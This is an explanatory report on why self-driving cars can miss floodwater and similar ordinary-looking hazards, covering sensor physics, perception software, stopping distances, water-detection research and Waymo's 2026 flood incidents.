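# Why self-driving cars miss hazards that look ordinary to their sensors

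## How does a self-driving car decide that the road ahead is clear?

In a self-driving car, sensors measure the surroundings, software interprets the measurements, and a computer steers, accelerates and brakes. Waymo, the industry leader, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Self-driving cars sometimes drive into floodwater, road debris or an open pit even though every part is working as designed. In these cases, either the sensor data looked like ordinary road or the software treated it that way.

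The kind of system determines whether a human is there to catch the error. The usual terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), with no human watching the road. The ODD is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system was designed for. Driver assistance, which goes up to Level 2, can steer and brake while a human supervises and takes over when needed. Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4, so they must recover from errors without a human taking over.

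This report covers hazards that nobody creates on purpose, such as a blocked drain. Researchers also study deliberate attacks on self-driving cars, like doctored road signs.

A driverless taxi is heading towards an underpass at 40 mph after heavy rain. Water has filled the dip from kerb to kerb, deep enough to float the car, and its surface is flat with nothing sticking out. Over the next few seconds, several layers of software process the sensor data about that patch of road and produce a path for the car to follow, either through the underpass or to a stop in front of it.

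### What the sensors measure

Cameras record light from the scene. Their images are detailed and in colour, so they carry most of the information about what things are, such as lane paint, the colour of a traffic light and the sheen on a wet surface. A single image does not show how far away anything is, and *A Review of Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* rates cameras as weak on three-dimensional position unless the software adds assumptions about geometry. Glare, darkness and dirt on the lens also degrade the images.

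Lidar fires laser pulses, typically at a wavelength of 905 nanometres, and times their echoes, as *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* explains. Distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, so a surface 49 m away returns its echo after about 330 nanoseconds. The echoes form a point cloud of up to 200,000 points per second, with very accurate positions.

The points do not fall evenly on the road. A rotating lidar mounted 2 m above the ground might have 128 beams spread evenly over 30 degrees from top to bottom, which is within the range of designs that review describes. Neighbouring beams hit the road about 20 cm apart at a distance of 10 m, roughly 5 m apart at 49 m, and tens of metres apart at 120 m, because they meet the ground at an ever shallower angle. An adult standing 49 m away still intercepts about eight beams. Manufacturers can reduce the gaps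 by concentrating beams near the horizon. At a distance, the lidar therefore measures upright objects in more detail than flat ones or the road itself.

Radar uses radio waves and measures an object's speed directly from the change in the echo's frequency. Darkness and bad weather have little effect on it, but it measures direction imprecisely. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a systematic review of sensor designs, also lists clutter and "ghosts" among radar's weaknesses. Ghosts are false objects that can appear when an echo takes an indirect route back.

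Waymo fits its cars with cameras, lidar and radar. The current hardware pairs 17-megapixel cameras with short-range lidars so that the software can match what appears in the image to a measured distance (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the sensors as both complementary and redundant, with radar compensating for cameras in rain, fog or dust. This redundancy works when the sensors fail on different things. Still water can cause optical problems for cameras and lidar at the same time, which leaves the car with less protection than one would expect from the number of sensors.

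### From points and pixels to drivable space

*To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of the field, divides conventional driving software into sensing, perception, planning and control. Perception runs several tasks in parallel to turn sensor data into a description of the road, the objects on it and the space free to drive in.

Object detection looks for objects from a list of types. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a typical production-style layout. A neural network arranges the lidar's points as seen from above and picks out vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. A tracker then links each object from one moment to the next with a Kalman filter, which takes a weighted average of the object's predicted position and its newly measured one. This lets the system identify the same object over time, estimate its speed and reduce the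 effect of one-off errors. A related task for camera images is semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, pavement, vehicle or another category.

Neither task detects water unless water is one of its categories. A labelling network without that category has to give the flooded lane the best-fitting label it does have, which may well be "road".

To catch things that aren't on any list, the same production-style system builds an occupancy grid. The software divides the ground around the car into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. *Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning* (2024) describes the conventional scale, in which 0 means free, 1 means occupied and 0.5 means unknown. Measurements raise or lower this probability. Suppose a laser pulse is twice as likely to pass over a free cell as over an occupied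 one. If a cell starts at 0.5, one such pulse shifts the odds of occupation from 1:1 to 1:2, a second to 1:4 and a third to 1:8, which is a probability of about 0.11.

Path-planning software often needs a yes or no for each cell, so the next step applies a threshold to the cell's probability of being occupied. Two thresholds keep unknown cells in a separate category, while a single threshold sorts every cell into drivable or non-drivable. A cell about which the car has no information has a probability of 0.5, so it counts as drivable if the threshold is 0.6. If the threshold is 0.4, the cell is treated as blocked, along with every patch of road behind a parked van. An ordinary grid also doesn't record why a cell is unknown. *Categorized Grid and Unknown Space Causes for LiDAR-based Dynamic Occupancy Grids* (2024) separates cells outside the sensor's field of view, cells hidden by an obstacle,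 and cells from which the sensor got no data. Missing data from the middle of an open lane should be more worrying than missing data from behind a van, but an ordinary grid gives both cells the same 0.5.

### What "clear" means

*Mapping LiDAR and Camera Measurements in a Dual Top-View Grid Representation* (2022) defines a grid cell as free if there are no obstacles within a certain range of heights above it. The evidence comes from laser beams that cross this range without hitting anything. The method sets the range with some care, because beams can also pass underneath a parked car. But the definition covers only whether something is standing in the cell, so a free cell doesn't necessarily contain good road.

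In the underpass, the beams pass through the air above the water and hit the wall or the ramp beyond. The band contains no obstacle, so the cells count as free under this definition. An open pit would count as free for the same reason.

"Clear" usually means that the system has no evidence of an obstacle. Positive evidence that the road is sound might be echoes from a surface at the expected height with the texture of tarmac, or a car ahead that has just driven across. A designer could require such evidence, and the 2022 method does let a measurement count towards "ground" if it is labelled as ground. But the label comes from the same sort of network that may classify water as road. The lidar in the example above also hits the ground only about once every 5 m along the lane at a distance of 49 m, so a car that required positive evidence for every cell might hardly move.

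Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) acknowledges that a clear road may not be safe. In its example, a vehicle is on fire ahead, and the right decision is to turn round or take another route even though the lanes may be physically open.

The stored map does not help much here either. Waymo's cars carry a high-definition map of the streets they serve, which the company treats as one more input that frees the onboard computer to concentrate on whatever is new. For the underpass, the map correctly records the lane, gradient and speed limit, but it describes the road when dry. If the sensors return little data from the road surface, the software will wrongly assume from the map that the road is dry, unless it treats missing data as a warning.

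Finally, the planner uses the tracked objects, forecasts of their movements, the drivable space and the map to produce a trajectory (a path with a speed at each point) that stays on drivable ground and avoids collisions. If its inputs show a grid of free cells and no object in the lane, the correct output is to drive through at 40 mph.

### What end-to-end systems change

Many developers no longer build the system in separate pieces. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" neural networks, which turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Such a network need not contain an occupancy grid or a list of object types. It learns from examples of driving which features of the scene matter. In principle, it could learn to stop when a dip in the road has a certain sheen, if its training included enough flooded dips.

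Waymo's current system combines three networks. The first turns camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other features quickly enough for split-second reactions. The second, a slower vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. During training, error signals pass back through all three networks. For this reason, Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the contrast between the two companies is exaggerated. In the same article, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says that "end-to-end" describes how a network is trained, and that a network trained this way can still have modules.

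Waymo keeps intermediate outputs that engineers can read, so if a car drives into an ordinary-looking hazard such as floodwater, they can check whether the fusion network reported anything there. This is much harder to establish with a network that outputs only steering commands. Waymo also runs a separate validation layer in the car that checks each proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. That layer offers limited protection against an undetected flood, because a trajectory through the water breaks no traffic law and collides with no object the system has detected.

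### Three ways to end up in the water

A hazard may leave no usable signal in the sensor data. At a flooded underpass, for example, the laser light bounces away from the car, the camera image shows a reflection of the underpass roof, and nothing in the data distinguishes deep water from a wet road. Better software cannot recover information the sensors didn't collect. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". The remaining options are a different sensor, a lower speed or another route.

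In other cases, the sensors detect signs of a hazard but the software misreads them. For example, the network may label an area as road even though the kerb is covered and the lane markings stop short. More training examples may fix this, as may a model that can recognise when a scene is unlike anything in its training.

A car can also act wrongly after its system recognises a hazard. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected "potentially untraversable" water but carried on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing by Waymo with the US road safety regulator. The perception system had at least partly worked. A more confident detection might have made the car stop, and real cases will often combine uncertain detection with a poor decision in this way. Still, improving the cameras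 alone would not address how the car responds to water that it detects but might not be able to cross.

A miss, or false negative, is a real hazard that the system does not report. Misses can happen because the signal is missing or because the system misreads it. A hazard that the car recognises and then drives into is not a miss, so a count of misses would leave out the April flood. The opposite error is a false alarm, or false positive, where the system reports a hazard that does not exist. Braking for a false alarm is called phantom braking, and it can surprise the driver behind.

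With a given set of sensors and a given model, reducing misses generally increases false alarms, because both depend on how much evidence the software requires before it reports a hazard. If the software assesses the road ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, a false alarm in just one of every 10,000 assessments would make the car brake unnecessarily three or four times an hour. One remedy is to wait until a hazard appears in three consecutive assessments. This removes brief, random false alarms, but not those caused by something like a plume of steam that looks solid every time. It also delays the response by a fifth of a second, during which a car at 65 mph travels almost 6 m.

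### Why distance matters more than detection

Stopping distance is the distance the car covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking. For a speed *v*, a reaction time *t* and a steady deceleration *a*:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

If a car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², then from 40 mph (17.9 m/s) it travels 9 m before braking and 40 m while braking, or 49 m in all. From 65 mph (29.1 m/s) it travels 14.5 m before braking and 105.5 m while braking, or 120 m in all. The speed is about 60 per cent higher, but the braking distance more than doubles because it grows with the square of the speed.

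The assumed braking rate and half-second reaction time are both reasonable, if a little arbitrary. UN Regulation No. 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane-keeping on motorway-type roads with a driver on call. It limits deceleration to 4 m/s² when a car stops itself because the driver has not taken over, and classes anything above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. For human drivers, the Texas highway department's manual *Stopping Sight Distance* (TxDOT) recommends 3.4 m/s², which lets most drivers keep control of the steering on a wet surface. A car's reaction time is mostly the time its perception software needs, according to *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), so the car takes longer to stop for a scene that takes longer to recognise. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) puts normal human reaction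 times at 0.75 to 1.5 seconds and has roads designed for 2.5 seconds.

| Assumptions | From 40 mph | From 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Car: 0.5 s, 4 m/s² | 49 m | 120 m |
| Car: 0.5 s, 5 m/s² | 41 m | 99 m |
| Human driver in road design: 2.5 s, 3.4 m/s² | 92 m | 196 m |

A self-driving car's detection range, the distance at which it reliably recognises a hazard, has to exceed its stopping distance. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) builds this condition into its test case of a robot vehicle approaching a stationary object. Suppose the system always recognises deep water in the underpass at 25 m. That would be excellent in a car park, but at 40 mph the car travels 9 m before the brakes act, has 16 m left, and enters the water at about 31 mph. Braking as hard as dry asphalt allows would reduce that to about 20 mph, but the asphalt around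 a flooded underpass is wet.

The UN regulation sets minimum detection ranges for this condition. A system approved for up to 60 km/h must have a forward detection range of at least 46 m, and the minimum rises to 150 m at 130 km/h. From 80 km/h upwards, the minimums are within about 2 m of the formula above, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s². The regulation also requires the car to lower its maximum speed when its actual range or grip falls short, which is the right rule for a wet night. However, the test authority checks the manufacturer's declared range by measuring how far away the system detects a road user. A car that detects pedestrians and vehicles at 150 m but standing water only at 20 m could pass, because the test doesn't measure the range for water.

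## Why can a flooded road look like ordinary road to cameras and lidar?

A car driving at 40 mph has to recognise a flood from about 49 m away. At that distance, its sensors view the water at a very shallow angle, so the surface acts as a mirror. The camera records a reflection of whatever lies beyond the flood, most of the lidar's laser light reflects away from the car, and nothing rises above the road for the software to report as an obstacle.

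### What a camera records

Some of the light that reaches a camera from a flooded road has reflected directly off the water's surface, and ripples scatter a little more light toward the camera. The rest has entered the water and come back out after hitting suspended mud or the road below. Nguyen, Milford and Mahony (2017) model these contributions separately in *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras* because their proportions change with the viewing angle. Only the light that comes back out of the water can show what is under the surface.

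The Fresnel equations give the share of light that a smooth surface reflects. They have one formula for light vibrating perpendicular to the plane of the incoming and reflected rays, and another for light vibrating parallel to it. For light that meets water at an angle *θ* from the vertical, with a refractive index *n* of 1.33:

*R*⊥ = [(cos *θ* − √(*n*² − sin² *θ*)) / (cos *θ* + √(*n*² − sin² *θ*))]²

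*R*∥ = [(*n*² cos *θ* − √(*n*² − sin² *θ*)) / (*n*² cos *θ* + √(*n*² − sin² *θ*))]²

Unpolarised light contains equal amounts of both polarisations, so the total reflectance is the average of the two. A camera 1.5 m above the road views water 5 m ahead at arctan(5/1.5), or 73.3 degrees from vertical. At that angle the Fresnel equations give reflectances of 28 and 8 per cent, which average 18 per cent. At 30 m the angle is 87.1 degrees and the average is 73 per cent. For a view straight down, the average is only 2 per cent.

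| Distance to the water | Perpendicular | Parallel | Average reflectance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 28% | 8% | 18% |
| 10 m | 51% | 30% | 40% |
| 30 m | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| 49 m | 87% | 78% | 83% |

How visible the water is to a camera therefore depends largely on what the water reflects. Under an evenly overcast sky, asphalt that reflects 10 per cent of the light looks a tenth as bright as the sky. Water 30 m away that mirrors the sky looks 0.73 times as bright as the sky, so it appears as a pale patch about seven times as bright as the road. A concrete wall might reflect 30 per cent of the light, but it faces only half the sky, so it looks 0.15 times as bright as the sky. If the water mirrors the wall instead, the water looks 0.73 × 0.15, or about 0.11, times as bright as the sky, which is almost the same brightness as the asphalt.

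The sky's reflection in the water fades as the car gets closer, and at short range the colour of the water itself outweighs it, according to Rankin and Matthies (2010) in *Daytime water detection based on color variation*. That colour isn't much help if the water is muddy, because a uniform grey-brown surface can look like worn asphalt. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *AGSENet* that standing water is also difficult to detect because it has no fixed shape, changes colour with its surroundings and is partly transparent.

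### What a gap in the lidar data can mean

A lidar detects a surface by the light that returns from it. Dry asphalt is rough enough to scatter each pulse in all directions, including back towards the sensor. Still water reflects part of the pulse away from the sensor, and absorbs or scatters most of the light that enters it. *Detecting Puddles and Standing Water* (2020), a Waymo patent application by Kunz, Silver and colleagues, gives roughly 10 m as the distance beyond which pulses may fail to return.

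Even a dry road returns very little light from far away. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022), by Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, gives the received power as proportional to cos *α* / *R*², where *R* is the distance and *α* is the angle between the pulse and a line perpendicular to the surface. On a level road, cos *α* is the height of the lidar divided by *R*, so the echo weakens with the cube of the distance. An echo from 49 m is more than 100 times weaker than one from 10 m, and a little water can make it too weak for the sensor to detect. Hahner and colleagues found that wet roads were the main cause of missing road points in their data. Their example is a motorway under just 0.53 mm of water, so a gap in the point cloud is almost no indication of depth.

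Things other than water also cause gaps in lidar data. *Scalable Surface Water Mapping up to Fine-scale using Geometric Features of Water* (2023) looks for water in aircraft lidar data by searching for missing points, and has to exclude ground hidden by tall buildings, where points are just as sparse. Water directly below the aircraft can also return as many points as land. On the road, a gap may be too small to stand out. If the lidar's scan lines are 5 m apart at a distance of 49 m, a pool 12 m long removes only two or three of them.

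Software that looks only for obstacles can treat a missing echo as clear road, while software that looks for drivable ground can treat the same place as impassable. *Issues in obstacle detection for autonomous mining and construction vehicles* draws this distinction for off-road machines.

Sometimes a pulse does return after bouncing off the water. Suppose a lidar 2 m above the water hits the surface 20 m ahead. The pulse bounces up, strikes the concrete face of a bridge 60 m from the car at a height of 4 m, and returns along the same path. The lidar calculates positions as if light had traveled in a straight line, so it places the concrete 60 m away and 4 m below the water. Kunz and colleagues treat these upside-down echoes as evidence of a flood. Their software flips the points back and checks whether they line up with a real object in the camera image. *Detection and Mapping of Specular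 Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022) also uses indirect echoes to find mirror-like surfaces that a conventional lidar might miss.

### What radar adds

Radar has a similar problem because still water reflects its signal like a mirror. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) explains that any surface that is smooth relative to the wavelength reflects this way. Car radars commonly work at 77 GHz, where the wavelength is about 4 mm, according to *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020), and the surface of still water varies in height by much less than that.

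But water, unlike the road, moves, so Kunz and colleagues propose looking for the spread of frequencies that a rippling surface adds to the radar echo. This is a useful independent clue, though probably a faint one. The radar has to detect ripples moving at 0.1 m/s from a car moving at 17.9 m/s, and water sheltered by a bridge may hardly ripple at all.

Few published measurements show how well this works. *Automotive radar* (2008) reports measurements on asphalt that was only slightly wet, with no ponds. Bouwmeester, Fioranelli and Yarovoy modelled the echoes from wet and dry asphalt in *Statistical Modeling of Polarimetric RCS of Road Surfaces for Scattering Simulation* (2024), which is useful for judging grip but does not test floodwater.

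### What an underpass makes worse

An underpass collects water because it is the lowest point on the road, and the dip can also hide that water. Where a level road drops into a ramp with a 5 per cent gradient, a camera 1.5 m above the road cannot see the ramp's surface until the car is within 30 m of the top. If the water begins less than 19 m down the ramp, the car is already closer to it than the 49 m stopping distance when the camera first sees its near edge. Real roads have a rounded crest, which changes these distances somewhat.

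Once the car is on the ramp, the dip helps a little. From 30 m up the slope, the camera is 3 m above the water, and the reflectance falls from 73 to 54 per cent. But the water now reflects a dark roof and grey walls, and the camera receives less light.

The roof and walls also weaken satellite signals, so the car has to work out its position mainly from its motion and by matching what its sensors detect to the stored map. The flood makes matching harder by covering the kerbs and lane markings. A position error of 2 m along a 5 per cent gradient puts the car 10 cm too high or too low on the map, which affects any estimate of water depth that uses the map.

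### From sky reflections to neural networks

In the early 2000s, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) worked on water detection for robotic off-road vehicles. *Daytime Water Detection by Fusing Multiple Cues for Autonomous Off-Road Navigation*, by Rankin, Matthies and Huertas, describes a method that combined several weak clues from a pair of colour cameras. One detector picked out bright, colourless patches where water might be reflecting the sky. Another picked out areas with very little texture. A third used stereo vision, which calculates distance from the difference between two images, to find reflections of trees. A reflected tree appears about as far away as the real one, but below the ground.

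Each detector could easily mistake other things for water. Snow and white rocks looked like reflected sky, smooth dirt roads looked like textureless water, and low branches could produce a false reflection. The team therefore classified a region as water if the stereo detector found a reflection there, or if the colour and texture detectors both indicated water. They developed these rules on just 25 pairs of images and left estimating the water's depth for later work.

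Simpler colour classification also made errors on still water. NASA Tech Briefs' *Detection of Water Hazards for Autonomous Robotic Vehicles* (2006) shows pictures of a Denver reservoir in which the software correctly labelled all the rippled water. When the surface was still, it labelled the reflected trees as vegetation.

JPL's later detector, described in *Water Detection Based on Sky Reflections* (Rankin and Matthies, 2010), calculated exactly which part of the sky each candidate patch of water would reflect and compared the colours. Rankin, Matthies and Bellutta tested the method on three approaches to a pond, under clear, overcast and cloudy skies. It detected the pond every time the vehicle was more than 7 m away, with false positives of at most 0.58 per cent. That is an excellent result, but only for one pond in open country. Water under a bridge has little or no sky to reflect. *Puddle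 detection* addresses reflections of nearby objects instead, using an off-road vehicle's lidar to measure the geometry of the scene.

Newer methods train a neural network on labelled pictures of puddles. Some include a reflection attention unit, which directs the network to reflections in the image. Zhang and colleagues' network uses self-attention, which compares distant parts of an image, because a reflection tends to resemble something elsewhere in the scene. It improved on earlier methods by 2.03 percentage points on Puddle-1000 (a standard set of road images), 1.06 points on night images and 0.62 points in fog.

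These gains are small, and the image sets behind them have problems. Puddle-1000 had 985 images and no lidar data, and Zhang and colleagues had to correct significant labelling errors before using it. It went offline when its storage service closed. Their own night-time set is also difficult to get outside China.

### What happens at a new flood

*FRED* (Malone, Demmel and Glaser, 2026), the Flooded Road Environments Dataset from Queensland University of Technology, provides a more realistic test. The team drove a Renault Zoe fitted with cameras, a 64-beam lidar and precise positioning equipment around five sites near Brisbane, getting as close to the water as they safely could, and collected about 5,340 synchronised samples. Three sites had major flooding, Mount Cotton had puddles, and Pullenvale had a stream running across the road. The team also returned to four of the sites in dry conditions.

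The lidar often returned no points from most of the water, so the team labelled the camera images instead. Researchers can project the points the lidar did return onto those images and copy the labels to them.

The team then tested five existing models on the images. It scored each model by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both the model and the human labels mark as water divided by the area that either marks as water. If a flood covers 1,000 pixels and a model finds 500 of them, it scores 50 per cent. If it also labels 500 pixels of shadow as water, the score drops to 33 per cent.

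| Model | Cambogan | Dairy Creek | Holmview | Mount Cotton | Pullenvale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab V3 with reflection attention | 31.06 | 6.93 | 18.82 | 86.88 | 17.99 |
| GA-Nav, trained on RUGD | 13.59 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 21.78 | 20.83 |
| GA-Nav, trained on RELLIS | 0.56 | 5.75 | 2.75 | 23.0 | 7.62 |
| V-Flood | 19.37 | 43.42 | 19.77 | 30.31 | 19.53 |
| YOLOv8 | 12.35 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 19.22 | 24.88 |

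The team trained the first model on data from Mount Cotton, where it scored 86.88, compared with 6.93 to 31.06 at the other four sites. Its Mount Cotton score mainly shows that the network could learn the site it trained on. The other models came from related tasks. GA-Nav classifies off-road terrain, V-Flood measures urban flooding from video, and the YOLOv8 model was trained on a general collection of water images. V-Flood averaged about 26 across the four sites other than Mount Cotton, while the model trained on FRED's puddles averaged about 19.

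All the models had trouble with distant water. At Cambogan, the model with reflection attention missed most of a flood at moderate range and outlined it fairly well only close up, when it may be too late for a car to stop. False alarms were also common, especially on shadows and uneven road surfaces, and could cause phantom braking in a working car.

Some of the low scores may overstate how well the models detect water, because the team gives an image full marks if it contains no water and the model reports none. At a site where a quarter of the images were dry, a model that never reported water would score 25. But training on puddles at one site and testing on floods elsewhere is a harsh test, and more varied training data would probably help. Five sites around one city cannot represent floods in general. These are also research models working from single camera images, so the results don't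 show how a company's production system would perform with several sensors and far more data.

FRED also confirms the positioning problem. The team tested eight methods that recognise a location by comparing a camera image with stored ones. All eight scored 100 per cent on the dry roads. On the flooded roads, seven lost about 5 to 8 percentage points on average, and the eighth lost 18. At Cambogan, where water covered much of the road, scores ranged from 61 to 90 per cent.

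### Polarised and thermal cameras

Polarising filters could help a camera tell water from asphalt. According to the Fresnel equations, water reflects perpendicularly polarised light more strongly than parallel-polarised light, so it looks different through two filters set at right angles. Nguyen and colleagues put a horizontal filter on one lens of a stereo camera and a vertical filter on the other, then drove along a country road and around a car park beside roadworks.

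On the country road, the best version of the system found 86 per cent of the water pixels, but only 38 per cent of the pixels it reported as water were correct. In the car park, only 22 per cent were correct. Many of the false detections were patches of wet ground, which also polarise light. The detection rate was around 90 per cent from 3 to 10 m and then declined, reaching 20 per cent at about 35 m in the car park, although the system sometimes found water beyond 100 m.

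Some of that decline is due to optics. In the reflectance table above, the difference between perpendicular and parallel light falls from 21 percentage points at 10 m to 13 at 30 m and 9 at 49 m. Light from the sky is already polarised, which can strengthen, weaken or reverse the difference. Correcting for this improved the results on the open road but not in the car park, where trees blocked the sky. The filters also let through at most 42 per cent of the light, which is a drawback in a dark underpass.

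Polarisation cameras were not yet on sale for cars when *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) surveyed the field. Batista, Bourbon and Pradalier (2025), in *Evaluation of Polarimetric Fusion for Semantic Segmentation in Aquatic Environments*, used one to find plastic bottles floating on rivers and lakes. The camera reduced errors from reflections, but the extra data needed more computing and could create new false alarms.

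Thermal cameras work in the dark because they record heat. At night, water is usually warmer than the ground beside it, according to Tech Briefs' *Detection of Water Hazards for Autonomous Robotic Vehicles*. The contrast may be hard to see from far away. JPL's researchers saw water darken in thermal images as the distance increased, for reasons they did not fully understand. Fresh rainwater may also be no warmer than the road.

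*Edge-Based Standing-Water Detection via FSM-Guided Tiering and Multi-Model Consensus* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) reports that combining colour and thermal cameras can detect floods day and night. The paper's own vehicle-mounted detector, built for farm tracks, takes the cheaper approach of adjusting the image score according to the weather. In tests, damp and cooling air with falling pressure added 0.14 to the score, which had to reach 0.40 to count as a flood, so a doubtful 0.30 would become an alarm. A taxi could use a weather feed in the same way, but it would raise more false alarms whenever it rains.

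### How deep is the water?

Detecting water isn't enough to determine whether the car can drive through it, because cameras, lidar and radar don't measure the distance to the road underneath. A camera captures only the top of muddy water, most lidar pulses don't return, and radar reflects off the surface.

*Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Centimeter-Level Flood Depth Estimation* (2026) reports that water deeper than roughly 15 to 25 cm puts an electric car's battery at risk of thermal runaway, a self-sustaining overheating. The paper adds that automated driving systems routinely exclude flooded roads from their operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they are designed to drive in, because their perception cannot estimate depth. A car can apply this exclusion only if it can tell that the road is flooded.

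One way to estimate the water's depth is to compare it with an object of known size. If a wheel is 65 cm tall and the bottom 40 per cent is under water, the water is 26 cm deep. Liu, Mohammadi and Taylor (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Vision-Language Inference for Image-Based Urban Flood Depth Estimation*, gave a vision-language model the dimensions of cars, people, kerbs and other familiar objects. On 654 photographs from New York, this cut the average error from 15.62 to 8.75 cm, measured against depths that residents reported. That error is still large when the limit is 15 cm.

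The 2026 model for electric cars estimates water depth with an average error of 0.40 cm, after training on synthetic images of vehicles in up to 40 cm of water. But the first car to reach a flooded underpass may have no other vehicle in view for judging the depth. *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring* (2026) shows that several established methods also depend on people or vehicles in the picture. Speed is another obstacle. The model in *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) handles only still images and needs more computing power than cars typically carry.

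A self-driving car's map gives it a better way to measure the water's depth. Kunz and colleagues described the method in a patent application that Waymo filed in 2018, more than seven years before its cars drove into floodwater in 2026. The car finds where the water meets the road and looks up the road's height there. Because still water is level, the whole surface must be at that height. The car then subtracts the height of the lowest stretch of road under the water to get the maximum depth.

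Suppose the lowest point of the road in an underpass is at an elevation of 10.0 m and the waterline is at 10.6 m. The water is up to 0.6 m deep, and the car should stop. On a 5 per cent ramp, the near edge of the water is 12 m before the low point, and a car that kept going would be in 0.25 m of water 5 m past that edge.

The depth calculation depends on finding the water's edge. With scan lines 5 m apart, the last echo from dry road could come from up to 5 m before the water, where the ramp is 25 cm higher. The car would then calculate a depth of up to 0.85 m, an error on the safe side. A film of water on the ramp can also make the car overestimate the depth, because the lidar may stop receiving echoes well before the flood begins. Checking the far edge helps distinguish a pool from a wet patch, because a pool's two edges are at the same height and a wet patch's need not be.

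Another Waymo patent, *Puddle occupancy grid for autonomous vehicles* (2023), combines camera and lidar data in a grid that stores the probability of a puddle in each cell. If the camera data give a probability of 0.7 and the lidar data 0.8, and the two are independent, multiplying the odds gives about 9:1, or a probability of 0.90. Their independence is questionable, since a thin film of rain can cause errors in both sensors at once. Patents also don't show which methods the cars use.

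Even if the car locates the waterline perfectly, it can only calculate the depth down to the road surface recorded in its map. If the flood has washed away part of that surface, the water there is deeper than calculated, and muddy water hides the damage from every sensor on the car.

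## What happened when robotaxis met floodwater in 2026?

Waymo's driverless taxis drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026 and in Atlanta in May, and a storm in November left several stuck in San Francisco. San Antonio is the best-documented case because Waymo had to describe it to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in a recall report. According to that report, the car detected the water but kept driving.

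Waymo's cars had already had trouble with floodwater in 2025. In Phoenix that September, cars carrying passengers got stuck in it, and the company paused service for three days, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. The next month, a car in Austin drove through standing water at 20 mph. The water hit its front, rear and underside, according to the copy of Waymo's crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

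### San Antonio in April

Waymo opened in San Antonio in February 2026 with a few dozen cars. In early April, about two weeks before the more serious incident, one of them got caught in high water at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive, according to Government Technology.

On 20 April, San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (11 cm) of rain, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). The area was under two flash flood warnings that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, and the current carried it into Salado Creek. Waymo spent most of the following Friday getting it out.

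Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". It described the defect as one where, on higher-speed roads, a car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. So on 20 April the system recognised the water as at least a possible hazard but responded wrongly. The company's first public statements had been about the weather. A spokesman said the car "was caught in the rising waters", which suggests that the water rose around the car.

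### Why would a car slow down and keep going?

Waymo did not fill in the report's field for the cause of the defect, so the explanation below is an inference from the report's wording and from how planning software generally works.

A car that stopped for every wet patch would be useless in the rain, so its software has to weigh the risk of deep water against the cost of stopping for a puddle. Let *p* be the probability that the water is too deep. Count a needless stop as a cost of 1, to cover the delay and the chance that the driver behind runs into the car, and count driving into deep water as a cost of *k*. Driving on then costs *pk* on average and stopping costs 1 − *p*, so driving on looks better whenever

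*p* < 1 / (1 + *k*)

If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as a needless stop (*k* = 50), the car should stop once *p*, the chance of deep water, exceeds about 2 per cent. If the designers set *k* at 5, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. A car that puts the chance of deep water at 10 per cent would stop under the first setting and drive in under the second. A depth estimate that is too low also makes the car more likely to drive in, because it lowers *p*.

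The defect was limited to higher-speed roads, which fits this explanation. Stopping in a 40 mph lane is more dangerous than stopping on a side street, so software that weighs this danger heavily will require stronger evidence of deep water before it stops.

Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for most puddles. It reduces the risk of skidding and gives the sensors more time to collect data on the water. But the extra time only helps if more data can establish the water's depth, which the sensors cannot measure directly. A car that keeps driving while its software estimates the depth may reach the water without a reliable estimate. Slowing down also does little to stop a current from carrying the car away once the water is deep enough to float it.

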